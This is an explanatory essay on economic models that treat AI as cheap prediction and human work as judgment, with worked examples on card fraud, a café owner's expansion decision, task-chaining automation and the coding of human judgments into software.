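# Prediction versus judgment in economic models of AI decision-making

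## What economists mean by prediction and judgment

Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb, three economists at the University of Toronto, describe artificial intelligence (AI) as a fall in the cost of prediction. They define prediction as using information one has to produce information one lacks. The missing information may be about the future, like tomorrow's weather, but a program that labels a photograph or flags a stolen bank card is also predicting in this sense. A decision also requires judgment, their term for working out how good or bad each possible action would turn out to be. In their account, machines supply more and more of the prediction, while people supply the judgment.

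They first set out the idea in *The Simple Economics of Machine Intelligence* (2016), an article for the Harvard Business Review website, and expanded it into a business book, *Prediction Machines* (2018). Two papers contain the mathematics. *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* circulated as a working paper in January 2018 and was published as a book chapter in 2019. *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* dates from May 2018.

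They equate AI with prediction because of what the technology had become by then. In the 1960s and 1970s, AI researchers mostly had human experts write rules for a computer to follow. Such systems played chess well and guided factory robots, but by the 1980s it was clear they could not cope with messier settings. Machine learning, the approach behind the recent advances, instead fits a statistical relationship to a large set of examples. The authors take no position on whether human intelligence works that way too. Their claim is about cost, and an economist can draw conclusions from a fall in cost without knowing much about how the technology works.

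### Complements and substitutes

Two inputs are complements if more of one raises the value of the other, and substitutes if it lowers that value. The 2016 article illustrates both with photography. Computers made arithmetic cheap, and people first used them for sums they already did, such as accounts. Engineers then found a way to do photography with arithmetic instead of chemistry. This made the hardware and software of digital cameras more valuable, because they work together with arithmetic, and film chemicals less valuable, because arithmetic replaced them.

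Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb expected cheap prediction to work the same way. Machine prediction is a substitute for human prediction, so skill at forecasting or diagnosing loses value. It is a complement, they argued, to judgment. If diagnosis becomes cheap, doctors will find more conditions at an early and treatable stage, and there will be more decisions about treatment to make. (The two papers show that this holds only under certain conditions.)

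One of the article's examples fits that argument poorly. Engineers made progress on self-driving cars when they stopped writing rules for every situation and had the software predict what a human driver would do. A reader pointed out in a comment that the software is then predicting an action, not the state of the world, so it replaces the driver's judgment instead of complementing it. The authors had already conceded in the article that the line between prediction and judgment "isn't clear cut".

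### The decision problem, with one thing missing

Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty, has a standard way of writing a decision down. A decision-maker chooses an action x from a set X of possible actions. How well the action turns out depends on the state, written θ, which is the fact about the world that the decision-maker does not know. The payoff u(x, θ) is how good or bad action x turns out to be in state θ, for the person or firm deciding. Before choosing, the decision-maker receives a prediction or signal s, which turns their initial beliefs about the state, F(θ), into better informed ones, F(θ | s). They then solve

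max over x in X of ∫ u(x, θ) dF(θ | s).

The decision-maker weights each action's payoff in every state by the probability of that state given the prediction, adds up the results for each action, and chooses the action with the highest total. Better prediction improves the probabilities, while the payoffs are given from the start.

Agrawal and colleagues keep all of this except the assumption that the decision-maker knows u. In their chapter, a human has to work out u, at a cost, for each combination of action and state, and they call this work judgment. They stated the division most neatly some years later, in *Machine Intelligence and Human Judgment* (2025): prediction assigns probabilities to outcomes, and judgment assigns values to their consequences.

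The chapter uses radiology as one example. Suppose software reports that a mass in a patient's liver has a 66.6 percent chance of being benign, a 33.3 percent chance of being malignant and a 0.1 percent chance of not being real. The doctor can order a biopsy or do nothing. Each action has a payoff in each of the three states, so there are six payoffs to consider, and none of them can be determined from the percentages.

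In the chapter, judgment takes time. In each period that the decision-maker spends thinking about a state, they find out the best action in it with probability λ. If they fail, they can try again in the next period, but each period of delay multiplies the payoff by a discount factor δ, a number below 1. Once the state is certain, the expected value of thinking until the answer comes is the undiscounted payoff multiplied by λ / (1 − (1 − λ)δ). With δ = 0.9, the multiplier is about 0.91 if thought succeeds half the time, so delay reduces the expected value by about 9 percent. If thought succeeds one time in ten, the multiplier is about 0.53, a loss of nearly half. When judgment is that hard, a sensible decision-maker may skip it and take a safe default action.

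*Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, the second paper, describes judgment slightly differently. The decision-maker starts with a rough idea of the payoffs and exercises judgment by noticing a hidden opportunity or cost that changes them. The paper says that people use judgment where nobody can describe the objective in advance in a form that a programmer could code, and it mentions intuition and drawing analogies in unfamiliar situations. This is a definition by exclusion, as the paper admits, and it makes judgment sound more mysterious than the first paper does. In both papers, thinking improves the decision-maker's knowledge of u, while prediction improves their knowledge of θ.

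### A card payment

The plainest example is credit card fraud. A bank must approve or refuse each transaction, which is either legitimate or fraudulent. According to an extract from *Prediction Machines* in Outlook Business, the leading prediction methods caught about 80 percent of fraudulent transactions in the late 1990s and 90 to 95 percent later. The chapter gives no figures for the payoffs, so the ones that follow are hypothetical.

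| | Payment is legitimate | Payment is fraudulent |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | 2 | −100 |
| Refuse | −10 | 0 |

The bank earns a small fee on a good payment and loses heavily on a fraud. If it refuses a good customer it loses the fee and some goodwill. Let p be the predicted probability of fraud. Approving is worth 2(1 − p) − 100p on average, which comes to 2 − 102p. Refusing is worth −10(1 − p), or −10 + 10p. Approving is better when

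2 − 102p > −10 + 10p, that is, when p < 12/112, or about 10.7 percent.

This is the decision threshold, the predicted probability at which the best action changes. It depends only on the payoffs. The 12 is what the bank loses by refusing a payment it should have approved, and the 112 is that loss plus the 100 it loses by approving a payment it should have refused.

Now suppose the software predicts a 20 percent chance of fraud. Approving is worth −18.4 and refusing is worth −8, so the bank refuses. But suppose the bank then learns that many good customers switch to another card for good after a refusal, so the true cost of refusing a good customer is 40, not 10. Refusing is now worth −32, while approving is still worth −18.4, and the threshold rises to 42/142, or about 29.6 percent. The bank should now approve, even though the predicted chance of fraud is still 20 percent.

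Finding out the true cost of an insult changes the bank's decision only for payments with a 10.7 to 29.6 percent chance of fraud. The bank approves a payment with a 5 percent chance under either set of payoffs, and refuses one with a 60 percent chance under either. The value of this information therefore depends on how many payments fall in that band. With perfect prediction none would, because the bank would know whether each payment was fraudulent. It would then need to know only that approving is better for a good payment and refusing is better for a fraud, which is true whether an insult costs 10 or 40.

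The example also shows the weakest point in the definition, which is Agrawal and colleagues' assumption that working out payoffs "is not a prediction problem". A bank could estimate from its own records how many customers leave after a refusal, and doing so looks very much like prediction. The assumption is easier to defend where records are thin, or where what matters is hard to measure.

### Finding out payoffs and setting the objective

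In ordinary English, "judgment" also includes setting the objective, which means deciding whose interests and which outcomes count. In the card example, given that the bank cares about profit, there is a correct answer to whether a wrongful refusal costs it 10 or 40, and someone with enough time can find it. But somebody has to choose whether the bank should also care about a customer's embarrassment at the till, even if that customer stays and spends as before, because no one can work that out from the bank's accounts.

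The models formalise only the first activity. In the equation above, the decision-maker already has a u and only has to discover it; no step in the mathematics selects whose u it should be. Many readers still interpret the models as a claim about values, and Goldfarb and Agrawal's own language encourages this. In The European's *Harnessing the predictive powers of AI*, Goldfarb describes judgement as "knowing which predictions to make and what to do with those predictions", and Agrawal says that AI "requires explicit decisions about what we value". Agrawal's remark is about setting the objective. People may well always have to do that, but it would not follow that they will always be the ones to work out the cost of refusing a card.

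*The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind* (2025) renames its authors' original concept of judgment "payoff judgment", which means knowing which action to take in a given state. It distinguishes this from "opportunity judgment", which means spotting a chance to start or improve a piece of work, as when a designer sees that a product could be lighter. Neither term covers choosing what the product is for. Below, "judgment" on its own means finding out payoffs, and "setting the objective" means choosing what counts.

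### Formal and real authority

Economists who study organisations distinguish formal authority, the recognised right to make a decision, from real authority, effective control over the decision. Agrawal and colleagues take this distinction from Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, who in 1997 analysed a superior with too many decisions to look into and a subordinate who gathers the information. The superior can overrule the subordinate at any time but often has no basis for doing so, in which case the subordinate in effect decides.

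Fraud-detection software can take the subordinate's place. A bank employee may have the right to overrule it, but if the employee approves every transaction that scores below 10.7 percent and refuses the rest without reviewing any, the score determines the outcome. The software then has real authority in the paper's sense, even though it has no intent of its own. In his slides for *Power and Prediction* (2022), the sequel to the first book, Goldfarb drew the general implication that separating prediction from the rest of a decision can change who has power over it.

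### What the authors assumed in 2018, and what they missed

*Prediction Machines* says outright that machines do not provide judgment and "only humans do", because only humans can express how much they like one outcome compared with another. Agrawal and colleagues are more careful in their papers, where they call judgment uniquely human "at the moment". In the 2019 chapter, they justify the assumption by saying that no AI could yet infer a person's payoffs, beyond some rudimentary experiments in closed environments. They acknowledge in a footnote there that they assume, and do not show, that only humans can judge. The equations would be the same if a machine did the thinking, provided that it took time. So if machines learned to judge, the results about when judgment is worth having could still hold, but the conclusion that people will be the ones who benefit could not.

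The book's ninth chapter, *Predicting Judgment*, contains a counterexample. It describes how Waymo, Google's sister company for self-driving cars, had to teach its vehicles to brake smoothly because sudden stops are unpleasant for passengers. Human drivers allow for this, but nobody could code every such consideration by hand, so engineers trained the cars to weigh comfort against speed, which is a matter of payoffs.

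Goldfarb discussed what the book got wrong in a 2026 podcast interview with the economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin, Justified Posteriors' *Avi Goldfarb on Prediction Machines, O-Ring Tasks*. He said that he had not anticipated how quickly language and coding would become prediction problems. The book discussed machine translation, but its authors had not really considered large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT that learn to predict text. Its main examples of disruption were driving and radiology, where the authors expected change too soon. Self-driving vehicles took longer than they expected, and there are still plenty of radiologists.

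Goldfarb attributed the miss to what the book had emphasised. It had three ideas: AI lowers the cost of prediction; when something becomes cheap, people find unanticipated uses for it; and data and judgment, the complements of prediction, become more valuable. For the first few years, he and his co-authors concentrated on the first and third, and told managers to list the prediction problems in their organisations, collect the data and decide what mattered to them. The second idea "kind of got lost", and Goldfarb now thinks it may have been the biggest. He said that looking for prediction problems is not how people think about using AI today.

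That is a significant concession, because prediction and judgment are much easier to separate in the card example, where the software reports a probability and the bank supplies the payoffs. When a language model drafts a contract or writes a program, the user receives something close to a finished action instead of a probability, and that output already reflects many decisions about what makes a contract or program good. Gans has nevertheless kept the framework. In UX Magazine's *What 'Cheap Prediction' means for Enterprise*, he still treats AI as an advance in computational statistics. *Training AI for When Humans Will Use It* (Bryan and Gans, 2026) models a machine that makes a coarse prediction of the state, which people then combine with their own checks and analysis.

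Agrawal and Goldfarb no longer give the same answer on whether only humans can judge. Euchner and Agrawal (2025), in *The Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, repeat that only people can weigh values, preferences and trade-offs. Goldfarb, in the Justified Posteriors interview, accepted that a machine with enough data can in principle learn to predict judgment. He credited the point to the economist Andrea Prat, whose comment on the 2019 chapter was published with it in the same volume.

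## When better prediction makes human judgment more valuable, and when less

If people do all the judging, better prediction could raise or lower the value of their judgment. In both of the 2018 models, the direction depends on whether judgment can still change what the decision-maker does. In the card example, judgment could not change the bank's decision once prediction was perfect, because the bank already knew which action was right in each state. Someone facing a less familiar decision may not know that, and a prediction can make it worthwhile for them to think it through.

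### Thinking only about the state that will occur

In *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, Agrawal and colleagues model a decision with two possible states, with probabilities μ and 1 − μ, and two actions. The safe action pays S in either state. The risky action pays either R or r, where R > S > r, but the decision-maker does not know which it pays in each state. Before deliberating, they believe it pays R in any given state with probability v, independently of its payoff in the other state.

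Suppose a café owner is deciding whether to open a second branch and doesn't know whether a developer will build an office block nearby. The branch could succeed or fail either way, because the offices would bring customers but raise the rent, while without them the street would stay quiet and the rent low. A successful branch pays 10, a failed one pays 0, and not opening one pays 6. Let μ and v both be one half.

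An owner who does no thinking stays put, because the branch is worth only 5 on average. An owner who has worked out that the branch would succeed with the offices and fail without them, but does not know whether they are coming, also stays put. Agrawal and colleagues assume more generally that the risk is not worth taking in either case.

Prediction alone is worth nothing here. If the owner learns that the offices are definitely coming, the branch still pays 10 or 0 with equal probability, and the expected payoff of 5 is still less than 6. Judgment alone raises the owner's expected payoff to 7. An owner who could work out both payoffs instantly would open the branch only if it would succeed in both states, which has a probability of one quarter. Adding prediction raises the expected payoff to 8, because the branch then has to succeed only in the state that will occur, and it does so with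 a probability of one half.

Prediction also saves work. Without it, the owner may spend weeks on the economics of a street full of office workers who never arrive. With it, all the thinking goes into the state that will occur. How much this saving matters depends on how slow the thinking is. Let m stand for the multiplier from the first section, λ / (1 − (1 − λ)δ), which is the share of a payoff that survives the delay. It approaches 1 as judgment gets easier. With a prediction, judging is worth

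m[vR + (1 − v)S] = 8m.

Without one, the owner could think about a single state and open the branch if the answer is favourable, taking a chance on the other state. That is worth

m[v(μR + (1 − μ)(vR + (1 − v)r)) + (1 − v)S] = 6.75m.

A more careful owner would follow a favourable first answer with a second round of thought, about the other state, and open the branch only if both answers were favourable. That is worth

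m[vm(vR + (1 − v)S) + (1 − v)S] = 4m² + 3m.

The m² appears because the owner may have to wait twice. After an unfavourable answer on the first state, the owner doesn't think about the second, because one failure rules the branch out. The owner can always skip the thinking and take 6.

### Why the result reverses when judgment is easy

In the model, a prediction arrives with probability e and is always correct. Raising e is therefore worth the difference between the best payoff with a prediction and the best payoff without one. Prediction and judgment are complements if that difference grows as judgment gets easier, and substitutes if it shrinks.

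| Ease of judgment, m | Best plan without a prediction | Gain from a prediction | As judgment gets easier, the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.75 | Stay put | 0 | stays at 0 |
| 0.75 to 0.89 | Stay put | 8m − 6 | rises |
| 0.89 to 0.94 | Think about one state | 1.25m | rises |
| Above 0.94 | Think about the second state if the first is favourable | 5m − 4m² | falls |

The table shows that prediction and judgment are complements when judgment is neither very hard nor very easy. Agrawal and colleagues make two statements about this range that seem to conflict, but each describes a different limit. In the abstract, they write that the two are complements "as long as judgment is not too difficult". In their second proposition, the two are complements while m is below the level at which a second round of thinking is worthwhile, and substitutes above it. When judgment is very hard, nobody attempts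 it even with a prediction in hand, so improving either input slightly does nothing for the other. Under the proposition this region still counts as complementary, which is true only in the loosest sense. When judgment is very easy, the owner would have thought about both states anyway, so the two are substitutes.

With a discount factor of 0.9, the range covers owners who have between a 23 and a 60 percent chance of finding the answer in each period. Owners below 23 percent gain nothing from a prediction. Those above 60 percent still benefit, but the benefit shrinks as they get faster. The prediction's value peaks at about 1.17 and falls to 1 for an owner who judges instantly.

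The gain from prediction falls because a prediction saves the second round of thinking, which takes a fast thinker less time. The remaining gain of 1 comes entirely from being able to match the action to the state. Prediction and judgment are "substitutes" only in the sense that improving one lowers the marginal value of the other. In this model, a prediction can never replace judgment.

The condition under which prediction and judgment are complements changed as the paper developed. In a draft marked "very preliminary", Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2017) made complementarity depend on the expected payoffs in the two states being "not too different". In the published model, both states have the same expected payoff, and complementarity depends instead on how easy judgment is.

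The model assumes that the decision-maker forgets the payoffs after each decision and has to work them out again next time. That suits a café owner opening one branch much better than a bank, which can work out the cost of a wrongful refusal once and use the answer for millions of payments. Agrawal and colleagues report that most of their results still hold when the decision-maker accumulates experience. They also extend the model to many states, where the effect of better prediction on the value of judgment depends largely on whether it lets a firm program its responses in advance.

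### Hidden opportunities and hidden costs

*Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* starts from a decision-maker who knows more. The state is now either good or bad, each with probability one half. The risky action yields R in the good state and r in the bad one. Agrawal and colleagues assume that the average of R and r is below S, so the safe action is again the default. A prediction reveals the true state with probability e.

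With probability ρ/2 there is a hidden opportunity that raises R by Δ, and with the same probability there is a hidden cost that lowers R by Δ. The two never occur together. Judgment can uncover either, but a person may be better at spotting one than the other, so the paper gives each a separate probability of being spotted.

In the café example, R = 10, r = 0 and the hidden effect is 5. The owner now knows that the branch will do well if the offices come and badly if they do not. A hidden opportunity, such as evening trade from a theatre, would raise the value of the good outcome to 15. A hidden cost, such as a clause in the lease, would reduce it to 5. Staying put still pays 6.

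Without a prediction, the owner plans not to open the branch. If the owner discovers the theatre, opening becomes the better choice, because the branch is then worth 7.5 on average, 1.5 more than staying put. Discovering the lease clause doesn't affect the decision, since the owner already planned not to open.

Now suppose the owner learns that the offices are coming and so plans to open the branch. Knowing about the theatre doesn't change that decision, because the owner would have opened anyway and had the evening trade regardless. Spotting the lease clause now matters, because the owner then stays put and gets 6 instead of 5. If the prediction is that the offices are not coming, the owner stays put and neither discovery makes any difference.

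So better prediction is a substitute for judgment that spots hidden opportunities and a complement to judgment that spots hidden costs. For someone who can spot both, the effect depends on how large the opportunities and costs are. The table shows the average gain per decision from each kind of judgment if each hidden effect occurs in one decision in five (ρ = 0.4) and the owner never misses one. It also covers a second case, in which staying put pays 7.

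| | S = 6 | S = 7 |
|---|---|---|
| No prediction: spotting opportunities | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| No prediction: spotting costs | 0 | 0 |
| Certain prediction: spotting opportunities | 0 | 0 |
| Certain prediction: spotting costs | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The 0.1 in the bottom row is one half (the chance that the offices are coming) times one fifth (the chance of a hidden cost) times the gain of 1. With the same owner and the same machine in both columns, perfect prediction cuts the value of the owner's judgment from 0.3 to 0.1 when the safe action pays 6, but doubles it from 0.1 to 0.2 when the safe action pays 7.

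The general condition follows from adding the two effects. For a person equally good at both kinds of judgment, an increase in e reduces the value of spotting opportunities at the rate

(ρ/2)[½(R + Δ) + ½r − S]

and increases the value of spotting costs at the rate

(ρ/4)[S − (R − Δ)].

Subtracting the first from the second gives

(ρ/4)[(S − r) − 2(R − S)].

Both rates should be multiplied by the probability that the person notices what is there, but this does not affect the sign. Prediction and judgment are complements overall when S − r > 2(R − S), where S − r is what the decision-maker loses by taking the risk in the bad state and R − S is what they gain by taking it in the good state. This condition fails when S = 6, since 6 is less than 8, and holds when S = 7, since 7 is greater than 6.

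The hidden effect Δ does not appear in the condition. A larger Δ raises the value of spotting opportunities when there is no prediction and the value of spotting costs when there is one. The good state has a probability of one half in both cases, so the two increases cancel. The assumption that the safe action is the default already requires the possible loss to be larger than the possible gain, but prediction and judgment are complements only if the loss is more than twice the gain.

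Agrawal and colleagues compare this to the "bad news principle" in investment theory, which they take from a 1983 paper by the economist Ben Bernanke. A firm gains by delaying an irreversible investment only if it might learn something that would make it abandon the investment, since good news would just confirm the plan. As prediction improves, more decisions start from a plan to take the risk, so the valuable colleague is the one who finds a hidden drawback.

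The two models give different results for easy judgment because they differ in what a person would do with a prediction alone. In the first, people never take the risk on a prediction alone, because they still don't know whether it is worth taking in the predicted state. They need judgment to give them a reason to act. In the second, a favourable prediction is enough reason to take the risk, and judgment can only give them a reason not to. To apply either model to a real job, one would first have to ask whether a person who knew the state, but had thought no further, would know what to do.

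The two models also lead to different advice about which machine to build. Agrawal and colleagues conclude in the chapter that as judgment improves, accurate predictions become more valuable relative to frequent ones. In the second paper they find that a person better at spotting hidden costs may prefer a machine that reports the good state more often but is also wrong more often, because the person will sometimes switch to the safe action before an error does any harm. They prove this only for hidden effects at least as large as the gap between R and r. The results probably differ because a mistaken prediction in the first model would lead the person to think about the wrong state, while in the second the person's search for hidden costs also partly protects them from the machine's errors.

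### Three skills in place of one

Both 2018 models leave out the labour of carrying out a decision. Agrawal and colleagues include it in *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, which models a worker who improves a piece of work in rounds. In each round, the worker first has to spot something to improve (opportunity judgment). They then try to make the improvement, and their chance of success depends on their effort and implementation skill. Finally, they have to recognise how to get value from the result (payoff judgment). The work ends the first time they fail to spot something to improve.

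Let p be the probability of carrying out an improvement, α the probability of getting value from it, B that value and c the cost of the effort. Each round is worth M = pαB − c on average. Opportunity judgment determines the number of rounds. Leaving discounting aside, a worker who always finds a first improvement will average two rounds if the chance of finding each further one is 50 percent, and five if it is 80 percent.

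A cognitive tool, which could be design software or an AI system, raises p or lowers c for any given effort. It also makes extra effort less worthwhile, so people with the tool try less hard. They are still better off, and the tool has a different relationship with each of the three skills:

- It is a substitute for implementation skill, under a condition that common functional forms satisfy. A draughtsman with a beautiful hand gains less from design software than one with a poor hand.
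- It is always a complement to opportunity judgment. The tool increases the value of every round, so it is worth more to someone who has more rounds.
- It is a complement to payoff judgment only if p is higher with the tool after the worker has cut back on effort.

In this account, AI therefore replaces skill at implementation. The third result, that AI and payoff judgment are complements, depends on AI making the work succeed more often. In the paper's example, a physician uses AI to help with diagnosis, and a better diagnosis is worth more if the physician can find a treatment for what it reveals. The physician looks less carefully than before, but Agrawal and colleagues prove that the combined diagnosis is still more accurate. They cannot prove this in their general model. If a tool makes people so much less careful that the work succeeds less often, good payoff judgment makes the tool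 less valuable. The worker in the model still gains, because the effort saved is worth more to them than the lost accuracy, but a patient would be worse off.

For one convenient functional form, the tool's total benefit is the number of rounds multiplied by t/s, where t is the quality of the tool and s is implementation skill. Payoff judgment then has no effect on the benefit. Suppose there are three workers, and a fully skilled worker's round is worth 1. Ana has full skill and averages two rounds, so she produces 2. Ben also averages two rounds but has half her skill, so he produces 1. Cleo has full skill and averages five rounds, so she produces 5. A tool of quality 0.2 raises their output to 2.4, 1.8 and 6, respectively. This reduces Ana's lead over Ben from 1 to 0.6 and increases Cleo's lead over Ana from 3 to 3.6.

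Agrawal and colleagues use this to explain why computers seem to have increased wage inequality while most studies of AI inside workplaces have found the opposite. New call-centre staff and inexperienced programmers gain most from AI assistance, as one would expect if it replaces implementation skill. In the model, inequality first falls and then rises as the tool improves, provided implementation skill varies enough relative to opportunity judgment. Benzell and Myers (2026), in *Automation Experiments and Inequality*, find the same pattern in many cases of a different model, in which workers decide whether to delegate each task to a machine. Neither result shows that AI has reached the point where inequality starts to rise. The closest thing to a direct test of the separate skills is an experiment by Roldán-Monés (2024), who gave an AI tool to randomly chosen participants in a university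 debating competition. Weaker debaters became clearer, while stronger ones improved in credibility, rhetoric and refutation, which Agrawal and colleagues interpret as judgment, although the experiment did not measure judgment itself.

The model also provides an argument against full automation, which requires someone to fix the judgment in advance. The automated system will then miss some improvements that a person on the spot would have noticed. Because the work ends at the first miss, a small drop in the share of improvements spotted causes a larger drop in value. If a person spots the next improvement 80 percent of the time and an automated system spots 10 percent fewer, or 72 percent, the system produces about 36 percent less value, all else equal. Agrawal and colleagues also argue that better tools make full automation less attractive, because they raise the value of a person working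 with the tool. This argument is weaker than it looks because they hold the automated system's own performance fixed while the tool improves, and an advance in AI would normally improve both.

The main results also assume that the tool changes p and c but not the worker's two kinds of judgment. Agrawal and colleagues say in their introduction that generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) provides some of both kinds. A writer who asks a language model what is wrong with a draft is getting opportunity judgment from the tool, so the finding that tools always complement opportunity judgment does not cover that case.

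### Jobs whose tasks depend on one another

Automation can also raise the value of judgment by leaving the worker more time for other tasks, even without hidden costs or unknown payoffs. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) models a job as a set of tasks whose qualities multiply together, so that one bad task spoils the whole. The idea goes back to the economist Michael Kremer, who in 1993 named it after the faulty seal that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. The worker has a fixed number of hours to divide among the tasks, so if a machine takes one over, the worker can spend longer on the rest and do them better. Gans and Goldfarb call this the focus mechanism.

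An essay on Alex Imas's newsletter, *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, works through the algebra. With n tasks, h hours and productivity a, the worker does each task at quality ah/n, and output is (ah/n) multiplied by itself n times. If machines of quality q take over k of the tasks, output becomes

q^k × (ah/(n − k))^(n − k).

Take a job with four tasks and a 40-hour week, where ten hours on a task produce a quality of 1.

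| Tasks automated | Output, machine quality 0.8 | Output, machine quality 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.90 | 2.84 |
| 2 | 2.56 | 5.76 |
| 3 | 2.05 | 6.91 |
| 4 | 0.41 | 2.07 |

In the first column, the machine is worse than the worker was at every task, yet handing over two tasks still more than doubles output. If only one task is handed over, a machine with 42 percent of the worker's original quality is enough to keep output from falling. In the last row, a worker who spends all 40 hours on one task does it at a quality of 4, so replacing the worker lowers output unless the machine can match that quality.

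The second column illustrates why Gans and Goldfarb expect firms to automate in bundles. Suppose each machine costs 2 units of output to rent. One machine adds only 1.84, so it is not worth renting. Two add 4.76 and cost 4, so renting two is worthwhile. Three add 5.91 and cost 6, so renting three loses money. A firm that considered the tasks one at a time would not automate any of them. Because the tasks are interdependent, the common "exposure" indices, which add up the share of a job's tasks that AI can do, will overstate how many workers it displaces.

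This gives some reason to expect human judgment to stay valuable. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans gives the example of a lawyer who no longer reviews documents and can take more care over strategy, and suggests that judgment can remain the bottleneck in medicine, management and the professions. But the same mathematics applies to whichever task is left to people. If machines did the strategy and people carried the boxes, careful box-carrying would become more valuable. The argument for judgment therefore requires a separate reason to think that it will be the last task to be automated.

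A worker who becomes more productive can still lose the job. If ten people each start making ten times as many calculators but customers want no more than before, the firm needs only one of them. The newsletter essay adds that a firm gains most from automating the final task, because it saves the whole wage only when no tasks are left for the worker. Gans accepts that once full automation becomes credible, the effect on pay is hard to predict.

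Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, give a reason why judgment might pass to AI earlier. They model production as a sequence of steps, in which AI can carry out several neighbouring steps as a chain. The cheapest arrangement may then give AI a step that a person does better, because AI already does the steps on either side. They also find that, in practice, AI is more likely to carry out a step when it carries out the neighbouring ones. On this account, a judgment call in the middle of an automated process is more likely to be given to AI than the same call at the end.

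### What the models take for granted

Judgment in the 2018 models may be slow or miss something, but it is never wrong. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge this in the second paper, citing psychological evidence that human judgment is biased. In the café example with S = 6, an owner who correctly spots a hidden cost after a favourable prediction gains 1, while an owner who imagines one loses 4 by taking a payoff of 6 instead of 10. The owner must therefore be right more than four times for every false alarm to do better than simply following the prediction. Without a prediction, the equivalent mistake is to imagine an opportunity, which loses 1, while finding a real one gains 1.5. Prediction therefore increases the loss from a mistake relative to the gain from a correct judgment when S = 6, but reduces it when S = 7, so the models give no general rule about how accurate a person needs to be.

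Each of the 2018 models also has a single decision-maker, who bears the consequences and faces no opponents. In these models, fraudsters do not study the bank's threshold and adjust to it. *Bicycles for the Mind* models a team in which one specialist spots opportunities and another evaluates payoffs, but the two share a goal and differ only in their skills. Even a single decision-maker may have too many decisions to think about each one, so the second 2018 paper lets the person leave some of them to the machine.

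The last assumption is that a prediction changes what people know but not their payoffs. Suppose the café belongs to a chain, and a manager who ignores a favourable forecast has to justify it to head office, at a personal cost of 2. Staying put is then worth only 4 to the manager after a favourable forecast. Opening the branch is worth 5 even to a manager who has found the clause in the lease, so the manager opens it anyway. Finding the clause no longer changes the decision and so has no value, whereas without the personal cost the forecast would have made it valuable. Whether people respond to real predictions this way is a question for experiments.

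## How human judgment can itself be learned and automated

In the models discussed so far, better prediction changes the value of judgment, but software never takes over any of the judging. Agrawal and colleagues relax this assumption towards the end of *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, in a version of their model with many states. In that version, better prediction increases the amount of judging people have to do, and recording and coding their judgments reduces it.

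### Ten explanations for a strange payment

Let N be the number of possible states. The machine can identify m of them when they occur and cannot tell the others apart. For k of those m states, somebody already knows the best action and has written it into the software. People therefore judge only the m − k states in between. (The last section used m for the ease of judgment. Here m counts states, and g stands for the ease of judgment.)

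Write A for the average payoff from knowing the best action in a state, which is vR + (1 − v)S in the earlier notation. If all states are equally likely, the average payoff per decision is

[kA + (m − k)gA + (N − m)S] / N.

Suppose a bank's software flags an odd payment that has ten equally likely explanations, such as the customer being on holiday, having a new phone, or having lent the card to a child. The bank can hold the payment and send an automatic text message, which is worth 6 whatever the explanation. Or it can approve the payment at once, which is worth either 10 or 0, depending on the explanation. Before anyone has thought about a given explanation, those two values are equally likely. Knowing the best action is therefore worth 8 on average, the mean of 10 and 6. If g is 0.9, an employee who has to work out the best action delivers 0.9 × 8 = 7.2.

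| Stage | m | k | States people judge | States left to the default | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 8 | 6.32 |
| 2 | 6 | 1 | 5 | 4 | 6.80 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 7.28 |
| 4 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 2 | 7.60 |
| 5 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 8.00 |

Between the first two stages, better prediction raises the share of payments that people judge from 10 to 50 percent. As more of their judgments are coded into the software, that share falls to zero by stage 4, although the software still cannot identify two of the ten states. It holds those payments and sends the text message.

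This is why Agrawal and colleagues doubt the common assumption that people will keep the most complex work. Where nobody can tell the states apart, nobody can do better than a rule that works well on average, and a machine can follow such a rule. They speculate that software will handle the most common states, because people know what to do in them, and the most obscure ones, because people don't know what to do. People would still judge the states in between. More complexity would then reduce the share of decisions that people judge. If N doubles to 20 at stage 3 while m and k stay the same, people judge 20 percent of payments instead of 40.

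The argument holds only if the default action is safe in states nobody has recognised. Holding a card payment is close to safe, but a self-driving car that stops whenever it is unsure may stop on a railway crossing. The software must also detect when a state is new. If it misclassifies a new state as one of the k familiar ones, it will apply the wrong coded action and no person will review the case.

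In the example, identifying one more state adds 0.12 to the average payoff, and coding one more adds 0.08. If judgment is slower, with g at 0.8, identifying one more state adds 0.04 and coding one more adds 0.16. So a firm gains most from coding the judgments that people find hardest, if it can code them. The formula leaves out wages, and including them would strengthen the case for coding.

Agrawal and colleagues also conclude that if a firm can program an action, it can specify that action in a contract. It can do neither for the m − k states in between, so it has to reimburse people for the effort of thinking or assess them subjectively. The chapter is less clear about whether firms would bring such work in-house. In its derivation, in-house work becomes more attractive as m grows and less attractive as k grows, but its closing discussion of airlines reverses both effects.

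### What an override reveals

The chapter does not model how k rises, but Agrawal and colleagues sketch the process in the conclusion of *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*. When a person overrules the machine because of a hidden cost, the intervention becomes data. After enough interventions, the machine can infer when such costs arise and stop recommending the risky action in similar cases.

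In the card example from the first section, an employee's decisions can reveal how much the employee thinks it costs to refuse a good customer. The bank has set this cost at 10 in its software, which therefore refuses any payment with more than a 10.7 percent chance of fraud. The employee overrides the software and approves a payment that scores 20 percent. Given the other payoffs, that makes sense only if a wrongful refusal costs more than 23. The employee then lets the software refuse a similar customer's payment at 30 percent, which makes sense only if the cost is below about 41. The two decisions together place the cost between 23 and about 41, without anyone asking the employee to estimate it. With thousands of decisions, the bank could estimate the cost for each type of customer and need the employee less and less.

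A firm could deliberately speed this up. Agrawal and colleagues suggest showing predictions more often, to prompt people to consider alternatives, but sometimes withholding them. The reason for withholding them follows from their model. A café owner with a favourable forecast opens the branch anyway, so the records don't show that the owner discovered the theatre. A log of overrides therefore contains only the judgments that changed a decision, so it is a skewed sample of what people know.

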